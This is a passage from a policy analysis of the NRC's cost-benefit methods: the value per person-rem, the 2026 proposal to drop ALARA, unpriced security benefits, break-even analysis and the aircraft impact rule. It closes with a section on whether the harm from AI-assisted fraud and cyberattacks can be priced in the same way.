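The critics also objected that the NRC had assumed cleanup would make contaminated areas habitable again within a year. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, many people stayed away far longer. The staff had tested other standards for return. In the filter analysis, they assumed residents would come back once their expected dose fell below a level such as 0.5 rem a year. A stricter limit would have meant less dose but more lost use of property, so the choice of standard changes how much of the loss depends on the conversion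 factor. In the Indian Point case, the Commissioners later accepted that the staff had to test slower and costlier cleanup.

The NRC's defense on evacuation is fairly good when it comes to health. People near a plant would usually have time to leave, and the risks estimated in the 2015 filter study met the safety goals even if they stayed. But evacuation doesn't protect land, homes or livelihoods.

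The last major omission was terrorism. In *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security of U.S. Nuclear Plants* (2016), a National Academies committee recommended that the NRC do a new assessment of spent fuel storage, covering both accidents and sabotage, in pools and in casks. The NRC deals with attacks through separate security requirements and leaves them out of its accident frequencies, and the 2015 filter study also excluded them. Leaving attacks out of a cost-benefit analysis gives them a probability of zero, although there is a practical reason for doing so. Attackers choose their targets and adapt to defenses, so it is hard to estimate from past events how often they will succeed.

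A rough calculation shows how much the frequency of fires matters. Suppose the transfer costs $50 million per pool and would prevent nearly all the damage from a fire over the next 20 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the transfer is worth its cost if the chance of a $125 billion fire is at least 1 in 37,500 a year. If the fire would cost $2 trillion, a chance of 1 in 600,000 a year is enough.

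In a 2013 study of one pool at a plant modeled on Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the NRC estimated the chance of a release after a severe earthquake at about 1 in 10 million a year or lower. At that frequency, preventing even a $2 trillion fire would be worth only about $3 million, so larger consequences alone would not justify the transfer at such a plant. Justifying it would also require a higher release frequency, whether from stronger earthquakes at other sites, other kinds of accident, or attacks.

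## The 2026 proposal on dose reduction below the legal limits

The filters and the fuel transfer were meant to reduce doses from accidents that may never happen. But nuclear workers also receive some dose every year from ordinary work, and plants routinely release small amounts of radioactive material into their surroundings. In July 2026 the NRC proposed changing how far plants must go to reduce these routine doses. The proposal would drop the duty to keep them "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and NRC guidance would give $5,200 per person-rem as an example of what a plant can reasonably be expected to spend on reducing them.

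### What ALARA asks of a plant

ALARA applies below the legal limits of 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. It requires companies, hospitals and laboratories that hold NRC licenses to reduce doses further where that is reasonable. The principle goes back to 1959, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection advised keeping doses "as low as practicable". Under the NRC's regulations, what is reasonable for reactor releases depends on the state of technology and the cost of improvements relative to their benefits, among other considerations.

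That definition calls for a comparison of cost and benefit but doesn't explain how to make it. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, every reduction in dose has some benefit, right down to zero. The cost of each further reduction tends to rise, because a sensible plant takes the cheapest steps first. Suppose a plant is planning a repair and has four ways to lower its workers' dose (the figures are illustrative):

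| Measure | Cost | Dose avoided | Cost per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead shielding | $24,000 | 8 person-rem | $3,000 |
| Rehearsal on a full-size model | $18,000 | 3 person-rem | $6,000 |
| Remote cameras | $40,000 | 4 person-rem | $10,000 |
| A purpose-built robot | $90,000 | 2 person-rem | $45,000 |

A plant that values a person-rem at $5,200 buys only the shielding. At $7,300 it also pays for the rehearsal, and at $11,000 it adds the cameras. Without a dollar value for dose, neither the plant nor an NRC inspector has a clear basis for judging whether the robot is reasonable.

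The NRC argues that this vagueness has gradually made ALARA stricter in practice than its wording. Licensees fear enforcement action, so they feel pressure to adopt any available measure, however little it reduces the dose.

### Why plants pay more than the NRC's value

As evidence, the NRC points out that licensees differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that their benchmarks are generally well above its own value, though it gives no figures. The Energy Department project whose representative commented on the 2015 draft used $11,000 per person-rem.

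A plant can have good commercial reasons to spend heavily on dose reduction, so high spending is weaker evidence of overregulation than it looks. Suppose a repair would give one specialist welder 3 rem, but the plant's own rules allow each worker only 2 rem a year. The plant would have to bring in a second welder, at a cost of $15,000. Extra shielding that removes 1 rem from the job would avoid that expense, so it is worth $15,000 to the plant even before counting any benefit to the welder's health. It could be worth far more if a shortage of welders would delay the reactor's restart.

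Spending of this kind would continue without ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't expect major changes at existing large reactors (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). He expects companies designing smaller reactors to benefit most, because they would know more clearly what protection they have to provide.

Another part of the proposal could reduce existing plants' spending by letting workers use dose allowance left over from the previous four years, up to 10 rem in one year and 25 rem over five. A specialist could then stay on a job longer, so each rem avoided would be worth less to the employer. The rules already let workers exceed the annual limit through "planned special exposures", but no licensee has used them since they became available in 1991, which the NRC blames on the paperwork. Under the new procedure,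 the employer would have to tell the worker the expected dose and its risks, and could not use the procedure for minors or for women who have declared a pregnancy. At the NRC's risk coefficient, an extra 5 rem raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Executive Order 14300 and the decision to keep the linear model

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order sets a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) required the NRC to reconsider the LNT model and ALARA, and specifically to consider "determinate radiation limits". Under a system based entirely on such limits, a licensee would only have to show that doses were below a fixed number.

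The NRC published its response on July 15, 2026. According to AIP, it had planned to publish on April 30 but postponed several times. The agency declined to base the whole system on fixed limits, because that would require a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and there is no scientific consensus that one exists. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. That is well below the 5 rem a worker may receive in a year, so a dose at the worker limit would still carry risk even if a threshold existed.

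*NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026), a summary by lawyers at Holland & Knight, argues that keeping the linear model makes the rule easier to defend in court. The NRC reviewed the model between 2015 and 2021 and decided to keep it, and little new evidence has appeared since. The NRC began that review in response to three petitions, which it ultimately denied, asking it to abandon both the model and ALARA on the theory that low doses are good for people.

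The same history makes it harder to argue against ALARA. In 2021 the NRC answered complaints about excessive cost by saying that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now writes that this description "remains true today" but that licensees and inspectors have not applied the principle that way. The agency considered only clarifying the requirement, but decided that would not bring lasting change.

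The public had until August 31 to comment. McDermott reports that in July the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months". The rule was still pending on August 27, when Brumfiel (2026) covered it for NPR in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### The evidence at low doses

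Nuclear workers are a good group for studying the effects of low doses, because many receive small doses over long careers and their employers keep records. Two large projects, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the American Million Person Study, are still running. Their results so far support a linear relationship between cumulative dose and the risk of some cancers, even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

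The international study's 2023 results, published in the medical journal BMJ, cover about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray of cumulative dose, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. For gamma rays, a gray is about 100 rem. Restricting the analysis to cumulative doses below about 10 rem roughly doubled the estimated increase per gray but made it less certain. If low doses were harmless, the estimate should have fallen. The study could not adjust directly for smoking, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

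The increase of 52 percent per 100 rem can be roughly converted for comparison with the NRC's coefficient. It is about 0.5 percent per rem, and about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so one rem would add about 0.1 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of one, or 10 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. The confidence interval gives a range of about 5 to 15, and the NRC's 5.8 is near the bottom of it. This makes it hard to argue that the $5,200 greatly overstates the harm. It doesn't show that 5.8 is too low, because the calculation ignores the delay between exposure and death and the differences between nuclear workers and everyone else.

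The main scientific case against the linear model comes from cell biology. Cells repair damaged DNA and can adapt to low doses, so harm might fall faster than dose. The NRC accepts that these processes complicate the relationship between dose and harm. But its staff concluded in 2012 that a threshold below which radiation does no harm was unlikely, because it would require repair to be completely effective at low doses or a single track of radiation to be unable to cause harm.

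E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) cites a survey of radiation protection experts in the journal *Health Physics*, in which only 3 percent thought the linear no-threshold (LNT) model was accurate and 73 percent thought the evidence about low doses was inconclusive. Sixty-one percent opposed changing the worker limit, and 53 percent wanted a higher limit for the public. The true risk at low doses could be lower or higher than a straight line implies, so doubt about the LNT model is not evidence for a threshold.

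In 2016, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommended lowering the annual limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5, because cataracts may form at lower doses than scientists had believed. The NRC calls the evidence for this preliminary and would keep the limit at 15 rem, although it would not let workers exceed that limit under the new five-year procedure. Uncertainty has led the agency to relax precautions against cancer, but the agency has not treated uncertainty about cataracts as a reason to tighten the limit for the eye.

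### The dose levels that trigger action

In place of ALARA, the NRC would require a "graded approach to dose management", in which protection becomes stricter as doses approach the limit. It gives three examples of trigger levels for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What follows |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 rem | The licensee must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 0.5 rem | The licensee must monitor the worker's individual dose |
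| Above 5 rem | The licensee must use one of the procedures for exceeding the annual limit |

The first two are already requirements, as Kriha and colleagues note. The examples add no level between 0.5 and 5 rem, a range in which a worker's dose can rise tenfold. Under the present rules, ALARA is the main reason for a plant to keep reducing doses in that range. Later guidance may add more levels, but for now the proposal relies largely on a cost test.

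### From an NRC input to a licensee's stopping point

Under the guidance, licensees could compare the cost of a protective measure with "a reasonably calculated cost-basis of an averted person-rem". The NRC gives its own conversion factor, $5,200 per person-rem, as one example. If a measure costs more than that for each person-rem it averts, the licensee would have an acceptable reason not to adopt it and to let workers receive the dose, provided their doses stay within the legal limits. Licensees could also justify a different approach.

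In a regulatory analysis, the $5,200 value is one input among several, and the Commissioners can decide against the result, as they did when they required severe accident vents. Under the proposal, the licensee would make the comparison, and the result can be enough to decide whether a plant may stop reducing dose. The value would then serve as a stopping point, although it was designed as a central estimate to inform a decision.

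With a common figure, plants would no longer have to guess what an inspector considers reasonable, and two plants facing the same choice could expect the same answer. The figure could also help workers at a site that now spends little on reducing dose, if inspectors treat cheap measures as reasonable. But the NRC describes the test mainly as a justification for not acting, and it is less clear whether a licensee would have to adopt every measure that costs under $5,200 per person-rem.

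The number is also poorly suited to some of the decisions it would be used for. It covers only fatal cancers, so a licensee who uses it alone gives no weight to nonfatal ones. The NRC lists "additional workers" among the measures a plant could compare with the standard, but sharing a job among more people usually lowers each person's dose without lowering the total. Under the linear model, that averts no person-rem, so the measure would fail the test whatever it cost. A plant would still have to divide the work if one person would otherwise exceed a dose limit.

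Another difficulty is that the plant can gain at its workers' expense. The value of a statistical life (VSL) behind the $5,200 comes largely from wage studies, so it suits workers better than it suits most other people. In those studies, though, the employer pays workers extra for accepting a risk. When a plant skips a measure that costs $6,000 per person-rem, its workers take the additional risk and the plant keeps the $6,000, unless wages rise to reflect the risk.

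### What follows from quoting 2014 dollars

The proposal gives the standard as $5,200 "in 2014 dollars", then describes the test as whether a plant needs "to spend $5,200 to avoid a person-rem". A plant that compares today's prices for shielding with an unadjusted $5,200 will stop reducing dose too early, because the NRC's figure for 2025 is $7,300. In the repair example, the plant would skip the rehearsal, which costs $6,000 per person-rem avoided, although the current value justifies it.

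In October 2026, $5,200 buys only what about $3,650 bought in 2014. The gap will widen each year if licensees keep using the unadjusted figure. The NRC's report on the conversion factor tells analysts to update it annually, so a licensee who follows the whole report will use the higher value. The new guidance could make clear which value to use by referring to the current one on the agency's website instead of printing a number that will go out of date, like the $1,000 that has been in Appendix I for more than 50 years.

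### Public doses and the 25-millirem level

For members of the public, the guidance would let licensees ignore projected doses below 25 millirem (0.025 rem) a year, a quarter of the legal limit. At or above that level, a licensee could use a cost-benefit test with the NRC's assumptions to decide whether to reduce doses further.

The NRC defends the cutoff by noting that licensees calculate these doses cautiously. For a reactor, they estimate the dose to a hypothetical neighbor whose diet and habits produce the highest exposure, so real neighbors receive less. According to the agency, even someone who received 25 millirem every year for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 9 in 10,000, compared with an ordinary risk of about 2,000 in 10,000. The agency's estimate uses a risk coefficient of 5 in 10,000 per rem. With the 5.8 in 10,000 used in the conversion factor, the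 added risk is about 10 in 10,000.

A cutoff based on the most exposed person does not account for how many other people receive a dose. Suppose a plant's releases give its most exposed neighbor 20 millirem a year and 50,000 other people an average of 2 millirem. The collective dose is about 100 person-rem a year, which the NRC values at a cost of $520,000. A filter that halved the dose would save $260,000 a year by that measure, but the plant would not have to consider one even if it cost only $100,000 a year.

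In practice, the loss is likely to be small. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied air emissions from 412 licensed facilities, it found that most exposed nobody to more than 1 millirem a year and that none exceeded 10. If today's facilities are similar, nearly all would fall below the cutoff for air emissions, and the cost test would rarely apply.

The NRC would also raise its constraint on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. A licensee may exceed a constraint, unlike a limit, but doing so triggers corrective action. A plant above 25 millirem would have to report its releases and consider repairs, and it could use the NRC's value per person-rem to judge whether the repairs were worth their cost. If they were not, it could propose a higher constraint below the public limit, so the cost comparison could justify higher routine releases. The EPA also has a say,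 because the present constraint supports its finding under the Clean Air Act that NRC rules protect the public with an "ample margin of safety".

The proposal depends on the legal distinction between adequate protection and additional safety. The NRC maintains that its dose limits already provide adequate protection, which leaves it free to consider cost when regulating doses below them. Its legal position is weaker on letting licensees apply for public limits above 100 millirem. The NRC proposes to remove the current ceiling of 500 millirem on such requests and asks the public whether "cost considerations" should be a factor in reviewing them. Under the D.C. Circuit's 1987 ruling, the agency may not use cost to decide what adequate protection requires, so it would have to decide that before considering cost.

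### What would happen to the $1,000 in Appendix I

The July proposal would leave the passage with the 1975 values of $1,000 unchanged. It would change the title of Appendix I, amend a paragraph about monitoring, and add a new Section VI. The separate draft that would raise the values to $5,200 is not part of this rule.

Section VI would instead give applicants an alternative to the old test. An applicant could design a reactor so that its releases give nobody more than an estimated 25 millirem a year, without having to compare the cost of treatment equipment with any value per person-rem. Applicants could still choose the existing sections, which use $1,000 per person-rem. A new plant might then be able to use either that value, which inflation has made obsolete, or none, while a plant that exceeded 25 millirem could use $5,200.

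### Whether doses would rise

The NRC (2026) justified the change in a press release, saying that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". This argument is weak because the linear model predicts a benefit at these doses that is too small for any study to detect. The lack of a measurable benefit therefore does not show that the money was wasted.

The press release also describes the dose limits as well below levels associated with known health effects. That description is reasonable for the public limit but much harder to defend for workers over a whole career. Someone who received 5 rem a year for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem, far above the levels at which studies have found more cancers. At 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, the added risk of fatal cancer would be about 12 percent.

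Almost no one receives anything like that now. The NRC notes that workers rarely approach even a small fraction of the limits, which it attributes to dose management "generally founded on ALARA practices". The safety of the change therefore depends on whether those practices continue after the requirement ends. Existing plants have trained staff, equipment and commercial reasons to continue them. A new company building a reactor on a tight budget, the kind of company the rule is meant to help, would have fewer of these.

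The NRC says the rule does not lower safety standards, because the dose limits stay the same and protection would increase as doses rise. Supporters outside the agency agree that change is needed but do not necessarily endorse every detail. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* calls the review of ALARA a legitimate opportunity to modernize. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research center, went further and suggested raising the public dose limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC kept the general limit at 100 millirem.

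The change would affect more than the NRC's own licensees. Many states regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the agency, and Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that they may have to revise their rules to match. The NRC would place the new requirement in a category where state rules must be "essentially identical" to its own, making it difficult for a state to keep ALARA. The Energy Department has already stopped using the principle.

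The NRC estimates that the rule would save industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000, or about $10.5 million in total. If the rule led to higher doses, the agency's method could put a dollar value on the harm, but its summary of the analysis gives no such value. At $7,300 per person-rem, about 1,400 extra person-rem a year would cancel out the savings, which is 0.1 rem for each of 14,000 workers.

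That comparison may make the rule look worse than it is. Some of the savings come from paperwork rather than from allowing more dose. The NRC expects licensees to spend about 37,000 fewer hours a year on it, mostly in industrial radiography. And if plants dropped only measures that cost more per person-rem avoided than the NRC's current value, the savings would exceed the value of the added dose. The rule is more likely to fail the NRC's cost-benefit test where licensees stop reducing dose at an unadjusted $5,200 per person-rem, or where they don't have to compare costs and benefits at all.

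## Benefits the NRC does not put in dollars

The conversion factor covers only fatal cancers, but safety rules can also prevent harms that have no agreed price. Nobody can estimate how often some of these harms, such as terrorist attacks, would happen. The NRC still has to weigh the benefit of preventing them against costs in dollars.

### What the conversion factor excludes

The NRC does not apply the factor to tissue damage or to doses that could kill quickly, because it holds that it should not price any single person's life. The factor would also undervalue such harm, because it counts only the chance of a later cancer. Suppose an accident gives one worker 500 rem within minutes, which would probably kill an untreated person within weeks. At $7,800 per person-rem, the value for large doses that do not kill quickly, the loss would be $3.9 million, less than half of the $9.0 million value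 of a statistical life (VSL).

The NRC's reason is less convincing for accidents that have not happened. Nobody knows in advance who would receive a fatal dose, and each neighbor's chance of receiving one is tiny, so the VSL suits these deaths about as well as it suits cancers. If an accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and would quickly kill ten people, preventing those deaths is worth 10 × 0.00001 × $9.0 million = $900 a year, which an analyst could calculate without any value per person-rem.

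Other benefits have no natural unit. The NRC's *Qualitative Factors Assessment Tools*, an appendix to the revised guidelines that the staff later withdrew, lists several, including defense in depth, security, public perception, morale, wildlife habitat and "improvements in knowledge". Some of these could save thousands of lives, while others mainly make the agency's work easier.

### The dispute over qualitative factors

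The NRC calls these benefits "qualitative factors". The staff relied on them when it recommended requiring filtered vents. In March 2013, the Commission declined to require the vents and told the staff to ask for detailed guidance on using such factors.

The staff responded in August 2014 with SECY-14-0087 (Satorius, 2014, *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses and Backfit Analyses*), which defended the existing practice. Staff could describe a benefit in words if there was no accepted way to measure it, no method for estimating it accurately, or no data. Under the 2004 guidelines, even a very uncertain number was better than none, but staff should not leave out a benefit just because they could not quantify it. In a backfit analysis, unpriced benefits could count only if they concerned health and safety or security.

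Satorius described four situations in which the staff use these factors:

| What the dollar figures show | How the staff use unpriced benefits |
|---|---|
| Costs only | They make the whole case for the action, as in security rules |
| Benefits greater than costs | They strengthen a case that already succeeds |
| Costs greater than benefits | They can lead the staff to recommend the action anyway, as with filtered vents |
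| Some priced benefits, with unpriced ones that are usually minor | The staff list them and leave the Commission to weigh them |

The third situation caused most of the problems. Satorius acknowledged a perception that staff could give unpriced benefits whatever weight they liked, so different analysts with the same information might make different recommendations. He proposed standard methods, and guidance on documenting how staff weighed unpriced benefits against costs. He warned that each analysis would take more work and that a formal method could make subjective judgments look objective.

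An example in the draft appendix shows how easily that can happen. An analyst compares three alternatives by scoring each on qualities such as suitability, weighting the scores, and dividing the cost by the total. The alternative with the lowest cost per point looks best. The first alternative costs 24 and scores 6.85, or 3.50 per point, while the second costs 20 and scores 6, or 3.33 per point. This ranking depends on the analyst's choice to count a suitability of "very good" as a 4, which can't be seen in the final figures. If another analyst made it a 6, the first alternative would score 7.25 and cost 3.31 per point, which would rank it above the second.

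The Commission replied on March 4, 2015, telling the staff to quantify costs as far as possible and to use qualitative factors "in limited cases", when a quantitative analysis was impossible or impractical. This was narrower than existing practice, since Satorius had reported that the staff used qualitative factors in most of their analyses.

The draft appendix said the analyst should then explain why the effect is hard to quantify, describe the strengths and limits of the evidence, and list all effects, with or without dollar values, in one summary table. If an effect without a dollar value changes the recommendation, the analyst should explain why, including who is affected, when, and how likely the effect is. The appendix cautioned that its methods did not replace collecting data or expand the role of qualitative factors. These instructions never became final.

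In August 2015, Representatives Fred Upton and Ed Whitfield asked the NRC how widely pending rules relied on qualitative factors. The NRC replied in *Responses to Questions* (2015) that only one proposed rule, on an engineering standard, was then before the Commission.

### How often the staff overrode the numbers

An enclosure to SECY-14-0087, the NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*, identifies 15 actions that the dollar figures alone might not have justified. Two of them reuse the figures of another action on the list, and the Commission refused to issue a third. These are some of the others:

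| Action | Year | Net cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Security at power reactors | 2009 | $590 million to $857 million |
| Fitness for duty, including drug testing and fatigue | 2008 | $445 million to $694 million |
| Emergency preparedness | 2011 | $60 million to $76 million |
| Protection of sensitive security information | 2008 | $16 million to $19 million |
| Aircraft impact assessment | 2009 | $4.9 million to $6.0 million |

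The low and high figures come from discounting at 7 and 3 percent. For 11 of the 15 actions, including all five in the table, the staff had not put any benefits in dollars, so the net cost is just the cost. Those figures therefore don't show that the rules cost more than they were worth. The complaint that staff override unfavorable numbers applies only to the few actions for which they had estimated both costs and benefits in dollars.

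The NRC's list of unpriced benefits for the fitness-for-duty rule, which it imposed partly as a backfit, includes public perception and workplace productivity. Neither is obviously a safety or security benefit, which gives critics another reason for concern. The NRC may have counted them only in the wider regulatory analysis, where it allows them, but the list does not separate those benefits from the ones counted in the backfit analysis.

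### Why security rules rarely have priced benefits

Under the NRC's 1997 handbook, analysts should quantify a rule's effect on security if they can and otherwise describe it. In practice they usually describe it. For the 2009 power reactor security rule, the staff said they had too little information and modeling to quantify the reduction in risk.

An analyst can estimate how often a pump will fail by counting how often similar pumps have failed. Attacks on American reactors are too rare for this method, and even a longer record might not help much, because attackers adapt to defenses.

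Attackers also undermine the calculations that make nuclear accidents look unlikely. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who knows that the plant needs only one will try to disable both. A Sandia National Laboratories paper says that safety methods can identify which systems need protection, but that adversarial attacks pose "fundamental challenges" to these methods (*Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, 2024).

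Even a reliable estimate for one nuclear plant could overstate the national benefit, because better fences there might lead attackers to choose another reactor or a chemical plant instead.

The NRC bases its most basic security requirements on a "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defend against, so it does not have to estimate how often attacks will occur. The Commission classed the 2007 rule on this threat as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost. For security beyond that level, it needs a way to compare an unknown benefit with a known cost.

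### Break-even analysis

One method is break-even analysis, which the NRC also calls threshold analysis. It works backward from a measure's cost to find how likely or how large an unquantified harm must be for the measure to repay that cost. In the draft appendix's hypothetical example, a rule costs $1 million and prevents a harm that people would pay $200 per case to avoid. The rule breaks even at $1,000,000 ÷ $200 = 5,000 cases. The analyst can then judge whether 5,000 cases is plausible without predicting the actual number.

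The cost of the 2009 power reactor security rule can illustrate how the method applies to attacks. The other inputs are assumptions that the rule provides 20 years of benefits and that a successful attack causes the same $18.3 billion loss as the severe accident in the earlier worked example.

1. The present value of the cost is $857 million, at a discount rate of 3 percent.
2. Preventing one attack a year for 20 years would be worth $18.3 billion × 15.0, or about $275 billion.
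3. Dividing the cost by that benefit gives $857 million ÷ $275 billion = 0.0031 attacks a year.
4. The rule therefore breaks even if it prevents one successful attack about every 320 years, across all the reactors it covers.

With roughly 100 reactors, that is about 3 in 100,000 per reactor per year. At a 7 percent discount rate, the answer is almost the same because the lower present values of the cost and the benefit offset each other.

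The result refers to attacks that the rule prevents, which are fewer than those that would otherwise succeed. If the new defenses stopped only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, such attacks would have to occur about once every 160 years for the rule to break even.

The size of the loss matters much more than the discount rate:

| Loss from one successful attack | The rule breaks even if it prevents |
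|---|---|
| $2 billion | One attack every 35 years |
| $18.3 billion | One attack every 320 years |
| $125 billion, the NRC's average for a spent fuel fire | One attack every 2,200 years |

Someone who expects attackers to cause limited damage would probably reject the rule, while someone who fears a fuel fire would probably accept it. The table shows that they disagree about how much damage an attack would cause, but it can't show who is right. Break-even analysis is less useful when people's estimates of the frequency also differ by a factor of a hundred or more, as they easily could for attacks.

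### The aircraft impact rule

In June 2009 the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately flew a large commercial aircraft into the plant. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025), the assessment had to show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact. The NRC wanted designers to build in protection from the start, so that a plant would depend less on its operators after a crash.

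The Commission did not consider the rule necessary for adequate protection. It estimated the costs but put no dollar value on the benefits. The main benefit it identified was "improvement in knowledge" of how a new reactor would withstand such an attack. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs.

At the original cost, this case was easy to make. With a 40-year license, a 3 percent discount rate and an $18.3 billion loss, a $6.0 million rule breaks even if it prevents one such disaster about every 70,000 years across all the reactors it covers. The cost was low because the large reactors that designers were then proposing already had strong containments, so most of the cost was for the analysis and the NRC's review.

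The NRC changed its view of the aircraft rule after President Trump signed Executive Order 14270 in April 2025. The order directed the NRC and other energy regulators to add conditional "sunset" dates to many of their rules, so that each rule expires on its date unless the agency extends it. The order exempted permitting systems authorized by statute. The NRC acknowledged that the aircraft rule belonged to such a system but included it anyway, because it considered the rule outdated and therefore within the spirit of the order. In December 2025 it proposed to let the rule expire, saying that the added safety for future reactors would not justify the cost.

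Three private citizens, the states of Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity raised significant objections. In January 2026, the NRC withdrew the sunset date for the aircraft rule but let those for the other rules take effect (NRC, 2026). Those rules expire on January 8, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026).

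Three months later, on April 8, the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) set a new expiration date for the aircraft rule. It will now lapse on April 8, 2027 unless the agency extends it, which it can do by up to five years at a time. The rule was therefore still in force in early December 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on September 1, lists no further step. However, the NRC left the aircraft requirement out of Part 53, the new licensing framework it published in March, so designers who use that framework are already exempt from it.

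The NRC conceded that it had given no details to support its claim about cost. It then offered several reasons for expecting the cost to exceed the benefit, some better than others:

- **More applications.** In 2009 the NRC thought new applications for construction permits or operating licenses were unlikely for 20 years, and it has since received several. This raises the total cost of the rule, but more protected reactors also mean more benefit, so it does not show that the rule is a worse bargain.
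- **Different designs.** Many newer reactors are small and may not need a strong containment, so adding protection against aircraft would cost far more. This is the NRC's best argument. But a reactor without a strong containment also has more to gain from protection, unless, as the NRC suggests, its design makes a large release unlikely.
- **Other rules.** Plants must still plan for large fires and explosions, and assess accidental crashes. Commenters objected that planning a response is different from designing a stronger plant, and the NRC agreed that the objectives differ slightly.
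- **Better aviation security.** The NRC says hijackings have become much less likely since 2009. Some of the protection is older than the rule, since American airlines had to install reinforced cockpit doors by 2003. The NRC can reasonably argue that the risk has fallen without knowing how high it was, but that does not show that the remaining risk is too small to justify the cost.

A break-even calculation could test the argument about designs. Suppose ten small reactors each needed $50 million of extra protection. Over the same 40 years and at the same discount rate, the rule would have to prevent one $18.3 billion disaster among the ten about every 850 years to break even. If a small reactor could cause only $2 billion in losses, the rule would have to prevent one disaster about every 90 years, which is much harder to believe. The NRC may well be right about some designs, but it has not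 published figures like these.

The NRC has promised a full regulatory analysis, with public comment, before it removes the rule. It did not prepare one for the sunset date, which it treated as an administrative step required by the president. The assessment stays in the licensing documents of reactors that have already been through it. However, the NRC accepts that once the rule is gone, owners could change the protective features under its ordinary procedure for plant modifications.

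### Too little weight or too much

The NRC had no dollar value for the benefit of the aircraft rule when it adopted the rule in 2009 or when it moved to let the rule expire in 2025. It judged in 2009 that the benefit justified the cost, but by 2025 it no longer did. The likely cost has risen, but without even a break-even figure, an outsider cannot tell whether the NRC thinks the benefit is small or has stopped counting it.

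The power reactor security rule shows the opposite danger, that unpriced benefits can be used to justify too high a cost. The staff accepted a cost of up to $857 million for benefits they described only in words. The description doesn't indicate what cost would have been too high, so it could also have supported a rule costing $8 billion. Listing several unpriced benefits together makes this worse, because a long list looks persuasive even if most of the items are minor.

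The Commission's 2015 instruction deals mainly with this second danger, by limiting when staff may rely on unpriced benefits. It does much less to stop the agency from counting those benefits as zero when it wants to remove a requirement. Sunset dates make that more likely, because a rule can now lapse unless someone makes a new case for it, which is harder when none of its benefits have a dollar value. Morgan Lewis reports that some future NRC rules will also expire after at most five years unless renewed. The agency proposed a broad revision of its security requirements in June 2026 and planned to finish it in January 2027, so it will soon face the same problem with much more expensive rules.

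The NRC would guard against both dangers if it had to give a break-even figure whenever it adopted or dropped a rule for reasons it had not valued in dollars. Commissioners who supported the 2009 security rule would have had to say it could plausibly prevent one major attack every few centuries. Those who want to drop the aircraft rule would have to say that the corresponding figure for new reactors is implausible. Either group could still be wrong, but others could challenge a specific claim about risk.

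## Whether AI harms can be counted and priced like radiation dose

Some of the harms people fear from AI are like the ones the NRC leaves out of its calculations, such as deliberate attacks and losses with no market price. Others, such as fraud, already have a dollar amount. To value an AI safeguard the way the NRC values a reactor upgrade, an analyst would need four things:

| What the method needs | What the NRC uses |
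|---|---|
| A unit of harm that adds up across people | The person-rem |
| A stable link from exposure to injury | 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem |
| An event frequency that a safeguard measurably lowers | A model of reactor accidents, run with and without the upgrade |
| A price for the injury | $9.0 million per expected death, in 2014 dollars |

Radiation itself does not fully meet these conditions. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is partly an assumption, and estimates of accident frequency are very uncertain. An AI harm could therefore fall somewhat short of the conditions and still be worth estimating.

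### Fraud and cyberattacks

Financial losses are the easiest case because they can be added together and are already in dollars. The hard part is estimating how often attacks succeed and how much AI changes that rate.

The most detailed attempt comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the AI risk group SaferAI. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four numbers:

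expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per successful attack

One of the nine covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The researchers first estimated the losses without any help from AI:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
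|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Average ransom, counting victims who refuse to pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

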